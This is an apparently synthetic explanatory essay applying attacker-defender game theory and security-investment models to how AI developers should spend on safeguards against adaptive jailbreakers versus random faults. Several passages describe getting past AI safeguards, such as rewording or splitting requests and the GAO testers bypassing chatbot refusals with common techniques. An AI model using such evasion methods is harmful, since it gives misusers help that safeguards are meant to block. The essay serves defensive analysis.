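# Adaptive attackers, random faults and the value of hardening AI models against misuse

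## What is the difference between an adaptive attacker and a random fault?

Attacker-defender allocation models describe mathematically how a defender should spend a limited budget on protection. Researchers built many of them for physical security. For example, a government may have to divide its spending on a power station between guarding it against terrorists, who look at the guards before choosing a target, and protecting it against storms, which strike regardless of the defences. Companies that develop AI models face a similar choice. Some harm comes from people who set out to misuse a model and change their approach when it refuses, and some comes from unintended failures, which turn up because the model answers an enormous number of requests. Money spent against one may do little against the other, and only the people misusing the model can respond when the defences improve.

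### Safeguards and ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually combine several. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, often using past attacks as examples. Classifiers are separate automated systems that screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Account checks control who can use the model or get wider access to it. *Navigating Dual-Use*, guidance on cybersecurity requests from the AI security company Irregular, describes responses ranging from allowing a request outright, to allowing it after verification (anything from a phone number to a full identity check), to refusing it.

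Monitoring can catch misuse that a check on one request would miss. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a public beta of a tool that flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversation data stay in the customer's cloud, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Other measures are taken before the model is released. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, includes filtering the training data and evaluating the model in its map of current practice.

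A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sometimes rewording the request or breaking it into smaller steps is enough, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Red-teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real misuser does. Hardening is spending that makes a safeguard more difficult to get past, and red-team results are one of the main guides to which safeguards need it.

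### Three kinds of threat

A random fault is a harmful failure that nobody tried to cause and whose chance does not depend on how anyone reacts to the defences. For example, a water pipe may burst in a hard frost. Insulating it makes a burst less likely and does not put other pipes at greater risk. Similarly, a user may ask an AI model for a cleaning tip and, very rarely, be told to mix two products that together give off a toxic gas.

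A fixed-effort attacker intends harm but uses the same method and puts in the same effort whatever the defender does. An example is a thief who walks down a street at night trying every car door and steals from the unlocked cars, but doesn't study the locks or come back with tools. A similar attacker on an AI model is a criminal who copies a jailbreak from an online forum, pastes it in, and gives up if the model refuses.

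An adaptive attacker observes the defences and chooses target, method and effort in response. A burglar who notices a new alarm on the front door may try a back window, go next door or give up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes AI examples, including groups that continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get round them. These cases are good evidence that adaptive misusers exist, but the company chose them because they were notable and new, so they don't reliably indicate how common such misusers are.

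Neither of the first two kinds of threat involves any reaction to the safeguards, but calling both "random" would obscure a difference in intent. An ordinary user who gets a one-in-a-million bad answer did not want it, and any damage comes from an accident, such as following the bad advice. A criminal who pastes in a known prompt wants the harmful answer and has a use for it, so a single success may do far more damage.

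Their failures also cluster differently. The user's bad answer is mostly chance, and asking again will almost certainly not reproduce it. The pasted prompt tends to work either consistently or not at all on a given version of the model, so if it works for one criminal, it will probably work for everyone else who copied it. A developer who learns of the prompt can therefore stop all of them by blocking it, whereas no single patch would prevent many unrelated accidents. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the two cases separately in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In one set of experiments, "non-adaptive adversaries" asked for instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In another, the models made rare bad choices although nobody was attacking them.

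### The arithmetic of random failure

Suppose that every request has the same small chance $p$ of producing a harmful failure, and that one request has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single request goes well is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ requests in a row go well is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs with probability $p$ on each request, the expected number of failures in $n$ requests is $np$. With $p$ at one in a million and ten million requests, that is ten failures, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. A test of 1,000 requests would find a failure only about one time in a thousand. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, this fault would occur about a thousand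 times daily, and the developer could easily have released the model without seeing it once.

The benefit of making a random fault rarer is easy to calculate. If the developer cuts $p$ by a factor of ten, the expected number of failures in ten million requests falls from ten to one. The chance of at least one failure falls much less, from near certainty to about 63%. The expected count is the better measure for harms such as bad advice that hurts one person at a time. If even one failure would be too many, the chance of at least one matters more, and after a tenfold improvement the developer is still more likely than not to have one.

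Requests in practice are not all equally risky. Jones and colleagues use a more general form, in which request $i$ has its own failure chance $p_i$:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

They found that the overall risk could be high even when no individual query was likely to fail, because small chances add up. They also note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest $p_i$. The expected number of accidental failures is the sum of the $p_i$, so it doesn't depend on how unevenly the risk is spread, but the unevenness matters a great deal once someone looks for the queries with the largest $p_i$.

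### What changes when somebody searches

Suppose every request to model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, while on model B one phrasing in a million always fails and the others never fail. Ordinary users sending ten million varied requests would meet about ten failures on either model, so the developer's accident statistics would look the same.

The difference matters a lot to an attacker. Model A has no bad phrasing to find, so an attacker needs about 700,000 requests for an even chance of one success, and as many again for an even chance of another. On model B, the attacker has to find the bad phrasing only once, and it then works every time until the developer fixes it. Finding it by blind guessing would take as long as getting one success on model A, but attackers can do better than that because refusals give them some information about what to try next and people share methods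 that have worked.

So an adaptive attacker violates several of the formula's assumptions. The attacker picks requests for their high $p_i$ instead of drawing them from ordinary traffic. The attempts are no longer independent, because each one builds on the last. Nor is $n$ fixed in advance, since the attacker may stop after a success, continue after a near miss, or give up when the search takes too many resources. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, a case their forecasts leave out.

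Adaptive attackers can defeat safeguards far more often than random faults would. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) estimates that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If failures were instead random and independent, with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, ten attempts would produce a failure about one time in 100,000. The exact ratio means little, because the one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration and the update's estimate describes skilled attackers against 2025 models. But no plausible accident rate would produce a failure in anything close to half of all ten-attempt runs.

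The attacker also doesn't need rare skills. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly asked the four most used chatbots for help with planning attacks. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026) reports that the prompts triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. The testers got past them every time with common techniques, and each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. Four tests are too few for a success rate, and GAO warns that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience. Still, counting only the initial refusals would have made these systems look much safer than they were.

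Bengio and colleagues draw a similar contrast for deployment-time monitoring and filtering, which can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are weaker against attacks optimised to make them fail. A safeguard can thus be much weaker against people who study it than against accidents. It can also become weaker against those people without changing, because attackers, unlike random faults, learn where it is vulnerable. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, therefore recommends regular reassessment in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, since safeguards robust enough at release may not remain so as new jailbreaks develop.

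The same problem affects calculations about layered defenses. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group ARI, gives an example in which each of five layers blocks 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five. ARI states this assumption openly, and it may be roughly right for accidents. But an adaptive attacker has good reason to look for one disguise that all five layers miss, which would break the assumption. In the worst case, any attack that gets past one layer gets past them all, so 10% of attacks get through, ten thousand times as many. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, and the block rates of the individual layers don't show where.

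### The parts of an attacker-defender model

A threat that responds to defences needs a model with two decision-makers, the attacker and the defender. Researchers have modelled terrorism this way since at least 1988, and many more began to do so after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (Paté-Cornell and Guikema, 2002) combined risk analysis with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. It ranked countermeasures on the assumption that terrorists favour attacks that are likely to succeed and that achieve what the group values. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) modelled defence against deliberate and accidental threats under a single budget. Its epigraph quotes the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that terrorists "analyze defenses".

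The parts carry over to AI misuse fairly directly:

| Part of the model | Terrorism | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The government protects a site, then the attacker chooses | The developer releases a model with safeguards, then the misuser tries it |
| What each side sees | The attacker sees visible protection; the government has to estimate the attacker's aims | The misuser sees refusals and suspensions; the developer sees requests but often not the purpose |
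| What each side pays | Protection costs money; an attack takes people, money and materials | Safeguards cost staff time, computation and some harmless requests blocked by mistake; a jailbreak takes time, money or computation |
| What each side gains or loses | The public suffers the damage; the attacker values it | Harm falls on third parties and on the developer's standing; the misuser gains useful help |
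| What determines success | The attacker's effort and the protection together | The misuser's effort and the safeguards together |

The order of moves depends on what each side knows when it chooses. If the attacker can see the defences before acting, the defender should choose them with the attacker's likely response in mind. If neither side knows the other's choice when making its own, Zhuang and Bier treat the moves as simultaneous, even when they happen at different times. AI misuse mostly resembles the first case, because anyone with an account can probe the safeguards, although a developer can keep some of its monitoring secret.

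The kinds of threat differ in what the chance of damage depends on. Zhuang and Bier write the chance of damage from a natural disaster as $P_2(d_2)$, where $d_2$ is the defender's investment against disasters. For an attack, they write it as $P_1(a,d_1)$, where $d_1$ is the investment against attacks and $a$ is the attacker's effort. With a fixed-effort attacker, $a$ is a constant, so extra protection lowers the chance of damage much as it would for a disaster. It is fair to group that attacker with random faults only in this sense. An adaptive attacker changes $a$ when $d_1$ changes, so the defender cannot tell what an extra dollar will achieve without some idea of how the attacker will respond.

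Zhuang and Bier assume that each side knows the other's costs and values, which they call a limiting assumption. They offer their model for qualitative insight only, because its quantities are often difficult to estimate. Paté-Cornell and Guikema illustrated their own model with fictitious numbers. The approach will probably help an AI developer more with the direction of a decision than with the exact sum.

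Hardening involves two spending decisions. The first is how much to spend in total, since each further dollar tends to buy less protection than the one before and has other uses. The second is which models and safeguards to spend it on, which harms to target, and how to divide the money between deliberate misuse and accidents.

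## How much should a defender spend on one target against each kind of threat?

The simplest spending decision involves one target and one threat. For an AI developer, the target might be a single model's ability to give one kind of dangerous help. The defender only has to choose how much to spend in total, not how to divide a budget. Zhuang and Bier illustrate this case with a formula that can be solved by hand. The solution shows that a defender should sometimes spend less, and sometimes much more, when the attacker can react.

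### How hard the attacker tries

Suppose the attacker puts in effort $a$ and the defender spends $d$ on protection. The target also has some built-in security $c$, which it has before the defender spends anything. For an AI model, that might be whatever reluctance to help with crime it shows before anyone pays to harden it. In Zhuang and Bier's example, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P=\frac{a}{10(a+d+c)}$$

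The attacker's effort and the defender's spending are in the same unit, say thousands of dollars. More effort raises the attack's chance of success and more spending lowers it, with diminishing returns for both.

The 10 keeps the chance of success below 10% however hard the attacker tries, which is much too low for many jailbreaks. This matters little, because removing the 10 would change the scale of the results but not their shape. It would have exactly the same effect as making success ten times as valuable to the attacker and ten times as damaging to the defender.

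Since $d$ and $c$ appear only as a sum, it is convenient to write $x=d+c$ for total protection. If success is worth $V$ to the attacker, the expected profit from attacking is

$$\frac{Va}{10(a+x)}-a$$

The attacker should keep adding effort until one more unit would bring in less than it costs. One more unit adds about $Vx/(10(a+x)^2)$ to the expected gain. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for $a$ gives the attacker's best reply:

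$$a=\sqrt{\frac{Vx}{10}}-x$$

The attacker's best reply falls to zero effort when $x=V/10$. Above this deterrence threshold, even the first unit of effort has an expected loss, so a rational attacker stays away. The defender must spend $V/10-c$ to reach the threshold. A target worth twice as much to the attacker needs twice as much total protection.

The attacker's effort can rise before it falls on the way to the threshold. It peaks at $x=V/40$, so if built-in security is lower than that ($V$ exceeds $40c$), the first money spent on defence makes the attacker try harder. When a target is almost unprotected, a little effort gets the attacker most of the success available, so more would add hardly anything. Some protection makes that small effort less effective, and if the prize is large enough, the attacker does better by trying harder to recover part of the lost success. With still more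 protection, the extra effort is no longer worthwhile.

The attacker never makes up all of the lost ground in this example. Putting the best reply back into the formula for success gives

$$P=0.1\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{10x}{V}}\right)$$

which falls with every increase in $x$ until it reaches zero at the threshold. The table shows the case $V=100$ and $c=1$, next to a fixed-effort attacker who stays at 2.16, the best reply to no defence at all. The figures for $V=100$ are fresh calculations from Zhuang and Bier's formulas and do not appear in their paper.

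| Defence spending $d$ | Adaptive attacker's effort | Adaptive attacker's success | Fixed-effort attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 1.37 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% | 1.8% |

The adaptive attacker tries hardest at a spending level of 1.5. A defender who assumed constant effort would expect the attacker's chance of success to fall by 2.2 percentage points there, but it falls by only 1.8. At a spending level of 6, the same defender would underestimate the fall, because the adaptive attacker has begun to give up.

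### How much the defender should spend

Now suppose that a successful attack costs the defender $L$. The defender moves first, knows how the attacker will reply, and wants to keep the sum of expected damage and spending as low as possible:

$$0.1L\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{10x}{V}}\right)+d$$

One more unit of defence reduces expected damage by $0.05L\sqrt{10/(Vx)}$. It is worth buying as long as that exceeds 1, which means the defender should stop at

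$$x=\frac{0.025L^2}{V}$$

If the formula gives less than $c$, the built-in security is already enough and the defender should spend nothing. If it gives more than $V/10$, the defender should stop at $V/10$, since that is enough to end the attack.

Below the threshold, the right level of protection rises with the square of the loss, so doubling $L$ quadruples $x$. It falls as $V$ rises, because a more motivated attacker offsets more of the protection, which makes each unit of partial protection less effective. Full deterrence becomes the best choice once $L$ is at least $2V$, meaning the defender would lose at least twice what the attacker would gain.

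AI misuse could easily meet that condition if $L$ includes everyone's losses, because a person who uses a model to help make a weapon may do far more damage than they gain in money. But a developer that counts only its own losses might use an $L$ well below $2V$. By the same formula, the developer's best choice would then be partial protection, while a government's would be full deterrence.

These results agree with Zhuang and Bier's cases in which the defender moves first. With $V=25$, $L=500$ and $c=1$, the formula gives full deterrence at a cost of 1.5, and Zhuang and Bier also find that the attacker gives up completely. With $V$ and $L$ both at 500, the formula gives $x=12.5$, far short of the 50 needed for deterrence, and they also find that full deterrence would cost too much.

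If the attacker's effort is fixed at 2.16, expected damage is $2.16L/(10(2.16+x))$, and the best spending is about $\sqrt{0.216L}-3.16$. For a random fault, suppose the chance of damage is $1/(10(d+1))$, the form Zhuang and Bier use for natural disasters. The best spending is then $\sqrt{L/10}-1$.

| Loss $L$ | Adaptive attacker | Fixed-effort attacker | Random fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.24 |
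| 100 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2.16 |
| 150 | 4.63 | 2.53 | 2.87 |
| 200 | 9.00 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 11.54 | 9.00 |

A defender should start spending when the loss $L$ reaches about 46 against the fixed-effort attacker and about 63 against the adaptive one. Adaptivity lowers the right spending until $L$ is near 100 and raises it after that. By $L=200$, the defender should spend more than two and a half times as much against the adaptive attacker as against the fixed-effort one.

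The reason is that the effect of an extra unit of defence changes differently for the two attackers. Starting from no defence, extra defence cuts the fixed-effort attacker's chance of success by about 2.2 percentage points per unit, but the adaptive attacker's by only 1.6, because the adaptive attacker responds by trying harder. Just before the threshold at which the adaptive attacker stops, the rates are 0.15 points for the fixed-effort attacker and 0.5 for the adaptive one. The last units of defence persuade the adaptive attacker to stop, whereas they bring ever smaller returns against the fixed-effort attacker.

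At very high stakes the order changes again. Spending 9 is enough to make the adaptive attacker give up, so the defender gains nothing by spending more, however large the loss. The fixed-effort attacker never gives up, and the defender should spend more than 9 against it once the loss exceeds about 680. A defender may be better off facing the adaptive attacker. At $L=200$, deterring that attacker costs 9 and leaves no expected damage, while the best defence against the fixed-effort attacker costs 3.4 and leaves expected damage of 6.6, for a total of 10.

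Only the shapes of these curves can be compared across kinds of threat, because the random fault starts with a 10% chance of damage and the attacks with 6.8%, and a dollar spent on preventing accidents doesn't buy the same thing as a dollar spent on stopping attackers. The fact that spending on the random fault starts at a much lower loss therefore means little. Spending on faults grows with the square root of the loss, while spending on an adaptive attacker starts only at a high loss, grows with the square of the loss, and then stops.

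The square-root pattern also appears in newer work on AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys an amount $\alpha$ of AI with capability $\theta$ and faces breach losses of size $\lambda$. If $\lambda\theta$ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on defence. Otherwise it should spend $\alpha(\sqrt{\lambda\theta}-1)$, so with $\lambda\theta=4$ it would spend one unit on defence for each unit of AI deployed. The rule has the same form as the one for random faults and has no term for an attacker's effort.

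### Does it help to move first?

So far the defender has moved first. Zhuang and Bier compare this with the simultaneous game, where neither side sees the other's choice. They prove that the defender can do at least as well by moving first if the attacker has only one best reply to the defender's choice in the simultaneous game.

A defender who moves first can always choose that same defence. The attacker has only one best reply to it, so the defender does at least as well as before, and may do better with a different defence. If the attacker had two equally good replies, one of them might do the defender more damage, and the argument would fail. With a single target, diminishing returns always leave the attacker with one best level of effort, but with several targets the attacker may have more than one best reply.

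The advantage of moving first can be large. With $V=25$ and $L=500$, the formulas imply that a defender in the simultaneous game spends 1.27, still faces a weak attack, and bears a total expected cost of 3.65. A defender who moves first spends 1.5 and faces no attack, so the total cost is 1.5. Full deterrence can't happen in the simultaneous game when the target is worth attacking, because a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing, and the attacker would then attack.

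Deterrence therefore depends on the developer's commitment to keeping its safeguards. A year with no serious misuse could mean that a safeguard was unnecessary or that it deterred attackers. If the developer cuts the safeguard because nobody is attacking, and attackers notice, attacking may become worthwhile again.

A defender who moves first doesn't always spend more. When $L$ equals $V$, the two games have the same solution, which fits Zhuang and Bier's finding for the case where both are 500. When $L$ is smaller than $V$, the defender spends less by moving first. With $V=100$ and $L=63$, the defender would spend 0.5 in the simultaneous game but nothing when moving first, because a little protection would mostly provoke more effort from the attacker. The attacker also gains from this. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, also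 consider games in which the terrorist moves first, and find that the two sides sometimes prefer the same order of moves.

Zhuang and Bier conclude that defenders should generally advertise their investments instead of keeping them secret. In their model, the attacker learns how strong the defence is, and this knowledge doesn't weaken it. But an AI developer that published how its classifiers work could make them easier to get past. The result therefore supports showing attackers that an attempt would take a lot of effort, but not how the safeguard works.

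### The 37% rule and its limits

A widely cited model of computer-security spending leaves the attacker's reaction out. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm protecting a set of information. An attack comes with a fixed probability, and without further security it succeeds with probability $v$. Spending $z$ lowers that probability to $S(z,v)$ but has no effect on whether an attack comes. If $M$ is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, the net benefit of spending is

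$$[v-S(z,v)]M-z$$

The firm should spend until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb solve this for two families of curves:

$$S=\frac{v}{(\alpha z+1)^\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S=v^{\alpha z+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is always below $1/e$, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing, and it is often much less. When $\beta=1$ in the first family, the best amount never exceeds 25% of that loss. For example, with $\alpha=0.00001$ and $M$ at \$400,000, a completely vulnerable firm should spend \$100,000, a quarter of its expected loss. If attacks would succeed only half the time, the best amount is about \$41,400, or 21%.

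They also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend, because in the second family it may cost too much to be worth protecting. With the same $\alpha$ and $M$, the firm should spend only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%.

The random fault in the example above belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first family, with $v=0.1$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, so the right spending on it never exceeds a quarter of expected damage. The same ceiling applies to the fixed-effort attacker, whose curve has the same form, but not to the adaptive attacker. For the adaptive attacker at $L=200$, expected damage without any defence is 13.7 and the right spending is 9, or 66% of that damage. A defender who stopped at 37% would spend 5, which is far too little to deter the attacker.

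Gordon and Loeb also restrict their model to losses that are not catastrophic, because they assume the firm cares only about average outcomes, which is unrealistic when one event could be ruinous. A developer worried about mass-casualty misuse therefore shouldn't rely on the 37% rule, even if it thinks the misusers wouldn't react to its safeguards.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who reacts. The attacker chooses how many attempts, $y$, to make, and each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $s$. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^y$, the same formula as for repeated random failures. If a success is worth $G$, the attacker stops trying once $s$ falls to $1-e^{-k/G}$, which is close to $k/G$ when $G$ is much larger than $k$. For example, if an attempt costs \$10 and success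 is worth \$1,000, the defender has to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 1% to stop all attempts.

Partial defence can also make this attacker invest more. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) plots a case in which each attempt initially succeeds 75% of the time, a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt and each unit of defence costs 1. The paper's formulas imply about 1.9 attempts with no defence. The number rises to 3.7 when the defender spends 2.15 and drops to zero at 6.88, which Ebel and Mitra call the "Price of Deterrence". They compare the rise and fall to an arms race that one side eventually abandons.

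The chance of a breach can fall even as the attacker makes more attempts. In the same case, it falls from 93% with no defence to 63% at the point where the attacker tries hardest. The equations in the 2022 paper show that the chance of a breach always falls as defence improves. The paper suggests that the defender's expected loss may increase with spending over some range, but this can be true only of the total of expected damage and spending.

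Partial spending can still be a poor choice. Ebel and Mitra find that the best policy is always to spend enough to deter the attacker, to spend something less, or to spend nothing. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender \$100,000, the attacker gains the same amount, and an attempt costs the attacker \$10,000. The defender should pay for full deterrence if an attempt's initial chance of success is below about 80%, and should spend nothing if it is higher. Just below 80%, the best amount to spend is close to the whole potential loss, far above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling.

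This attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, unlike many people who look for jailbreaks. To deter someone who does learn, the defender would presumably have to make the initial chance of success lower than the formula implies.

### Which results depend on the assumed curve?

Nobody has measured the curve that links a developer's spending to an attacker's success, so it matters which results would survive a different one. A simple test is to replace Zhuang and Bier's formula with

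$$P=0.1\left(1-e^{-a/x}\right)$$

This also has diminishing returns to effort, and is close to Ebel and Mitra's formula when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. With $V=100$ and $c=1$, the deterrence threshold is still a spending level of 9. But under the attacker's best reply, the chance of success is now $0.1-0.01x$, which falls linearly with spending. Each unit of defence therefore prevents the same damage, $0.01L$, however much the defender has already bought, so all nine units are worth buying if $L$ is above 100 and none are if it is below.

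Against a fixed-effort attacker on the same curve, the right spending would be about 2.4 at $L=100$ and 4.5 at $L=200$. The main lesson therefore holds even more sharply, since adaptivity reduces the right spending to zero below a loss of 100 and roughly doubles it at 200. The smooth rise between losses of 63 and 200 disappears, so it came from the particular formula. A developer shouldn't put much weight on exact recommendations for intermediate amounts.

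These formulas also imply that more defence always lowers the attacker's success. Zhuang and Bier split the effect of an extra unit of defence into a direct reduction in risk and an indirect change through the attacker's effort. Their general assumptions don't fix the size of the indirect part. If returns to effort diminish very slowly, a slight increase in defence could prompt a lot of extra effort, and the attacker's success could rise over some range. They give no example of this, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

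The 37% ceiling is more fragile and can fail even when nobody reacts. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructs curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's stated conditions but justify spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition brings the figure close to 100%. On these curves, a finite amount of spending reduces the probability of a breach to zero or very nearly zero, so it is worth spending most of that amount. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that later mathematicians extended the 37% rule to a large array of curves, so it holds for more than the two original formulas. But Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume the standard curves describe any real system, and that applies at least as much to jailbreaks.

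The deterrence threshold depends partly on the cost of the attacker's first bit of effort. In the example, every unit of effort costs the same. Zhuang and Bier also try a cost of $a^2$, so that the first small effort costs almost nothing and further effort costs steadily more. The attacker's effort then shrinks towards zero as the defence improves but never reaches it. This may be closer to AI misuse, where typing one more prompt takes almost no effort. Account suspensions and identity checks could matter here because they raise the cost of the first attempt, largely regardless of how well they block any single request.

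The most important assumption is that enough defence can bring the attacker's success down to zero. Zhuang and Bier describe this as the key assumption behind their result that the attacker eventually gives up. Suppose instead that spending stops helping once total protection reaches 6, perhaps because nobody knows how to fix the remaining weaknesses. With $V=100$, the defender then cannot reach the threshold of 10. At $L=200$ the defender should still spend 5, compared with 3.4 against the fixed-effort attacker. But the adaptive attacker keeps attacking and succeeds 2.3% of the time, however much more the defender spends. A limit of 12 would make no difference, because the attacker would already have given up.

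Gordon and Loeb note that the 37% ceiling still holds when part of the chance of a breach comes from sources beyond the firm's control, at least for their first family of curves. The firm spends only on the part it can change. The remaining weakness matters more with an adaptive attacker, who can concentrate on it.

Whether AI safeguards can get close enough to zero depends partly on how many ways past them there are. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender who repeatedly tests a system and repairs what the tests find. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, and each one that still works has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of discovery in every round. If every repair works and none is later undone, the chance that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is at most

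$$N(1-\epsilon)^t$$

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and the defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having fixed them all. The attacker's success rate therefore eventually falls to zero if the list of attacks is fixed and finite.

The result changes if the list keeps growing, for instance when new versions of a model accept longer conversations or can use more tools. The defender may then fix every attack eventually and still have some unfixed attack at every moment. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a persistent attacker can keep looking for whatever remains, so eventual protection against each attack doesn't show that the current risk is negligible. Their condition that repairs must last is also hard to meet, since further training can weaken working safeguards.

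Deterrence is possible even if a model has an endless supply of weaknesses, because an attacker gives up when finding the next one costs more than it is worth. A developer therefore needs to know how fast the cost of finding a working jailbreak rises with spending on hardening, and whether that cost can exceed the jailbreak's value to the people looking for it.

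## How should a budget be divided, and what if the kind of threat is unknown?

A developer guarding against several kinds of misuse may not be able to afford full deterrence for all of them, so it has to divide a limited budget. Instead of trying harder against a strong safeguard, an adaptive attacker can then turn to whatever the developer has protected less well, an option that the single-target models leave out.

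### Concentrating or spreading the money

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a budget among sites where damage falls linearly as spending rises. If the site is hit at random, the defender should concentrate the money where it has the most effect, but if an opponent chooses the site, the defender should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

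Suppose a developer has a budget of 20 to divide between two misuse domains, fraud and hacking. Without safeguards, an attack would do 100 units of damage in fraud or 80 in hacking. Each unit spent on safeguards reduces the damage by 2 in fraud and by 4 in hacking. If the developer spends $x$ on fraud and $y$ on hacking, an attack does $100-2x$ damage in fraud or $80-4y$ in hacking. If the whole budget is spent, $x=20-y$, so these become $60+2y$ and $80-4y$.

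If there will be one attack, equally likely to be in either domain, the expected damage is the average of the damage in the two domains, $70-y$. Every unit moved from fraud to hacking lowers this average, so all 20 should go to hacking. A hacking attack would then do no damage and a fraud attack would still do 100, for an average of 50.

An adaptive attacker who saw this plan would choose fraud and do damage of 100. Against that attacker, the developer should make the larger of the two damages as small as possible. As $y$ rises, the damage in fraud goes up and the damage in hacking comes down, so the larger one is lowest where they are equal:

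$$60+2y=80-4y$$

This gives $y=3.3$ and $x=16.7$. Damage is 66.7 in either domain, so the attacker gains nothing by picking one over the other. Most of the money now goes to the domain where each unit has half as much effect.

Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, prove that with two sites the best plan against an adaptive attacker is unique. The plan equalises the expected losses at the two sites where possible. If one site would remain the more attractive target even after receiving the whole budget, the whole budget should go there. In the fraud and hacking example, this happens with any budget up to 10. A developer with 10 to spend should put all of it into defences against fraud if the attacker is adaptive, and all of it into defences against hacking if the threat is random.

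The contrast is this stark only because the damage falls in straight lines. Azim and Abdallah also work through a case in which an attack's chance of success falls exponentially with spending. The two sites are worth 1 and $A$, the budget is $R$, and the best amount to spend on the first site is

$$r^*=\frac{R-\ln A}{2}$$

With a budget of 10 and a second site worth twice as much as the first, a split of 4.65 and 5.35 is best against both an adaptive attacker and a random threat that is equally likely to hit either site. On an exponential curve, each extra unit removes the same fraction of the remaining expected loss, so it helps most at the site where that loss is highest, which is also the site an adaptive attacker would choose. A developer whose spending has strongly diminishing returns in every domain therefore risks less by misjudging the kind of threat than one whose returns are constant.

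### What it costs to plan for the wrong threat

The table shows how each plan for dividing the budget between fraud and hacking performs against both kinds of threat. The proportional plan divides it 100 to 80, in proportion to the damage there would be in each domain without protection.

| Plan | Spending on fraud | Spending on hacking | Expected damage if chance picks the domain | Damage if an adaptive attacker picks it |
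|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-based | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Game-based | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Proportional | 11.1 | 8.9 | 61.1 | 77.8 |

A developer that uses the chance-based plan against an adaptive attacker suffers 33.3 more damage than it would with the game-based plan. Using the game-based plan against a random threat adds 16.7. If the threat is adaptive with probability $q$, expected damage is $50+50q$ under the chance-based plan and 66.7 under the game-based plan. The game-based plan is better whenever $q$ is above one-third, so it can be the right choice even if a random threat is nearly twice as likely as an adaptive attacker.

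No compromise between the two plans has lower expected damage than both, because everything in the example is linear. A compromise can still make sense for a developer that has no idea what $q$ is. The proportional plan does 11.1 worse than the best plan against either kind of threat, and no other split has a smaller worst-case gap. It is a coincidence that the proportional plan is the safest split here, and with a budget of 15 a slightly different split would be safest.

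Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied the same uncertainty with many targets. A government divides a fixed budget, and a terrorist then attacks. With probability $q$, the terrorist is adaptive and strikes wherever the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise the terrorist strikes target $i$ with a fixed probability $h_i$, whatever the defences are, and so behaves like a fixed-effort attacker. If the government spends $c_i$ on a target worth $x_i$, an attack there succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda c_i}$, where $\lambda$ measures how cost-effective protection is. When an attack is certain to come, the expected loss is

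$$q\max_i\{e^{-\lambda c_i}x_i\}+(1-q)\sum_i h_i e^{-\lambda c_i}x_i$$

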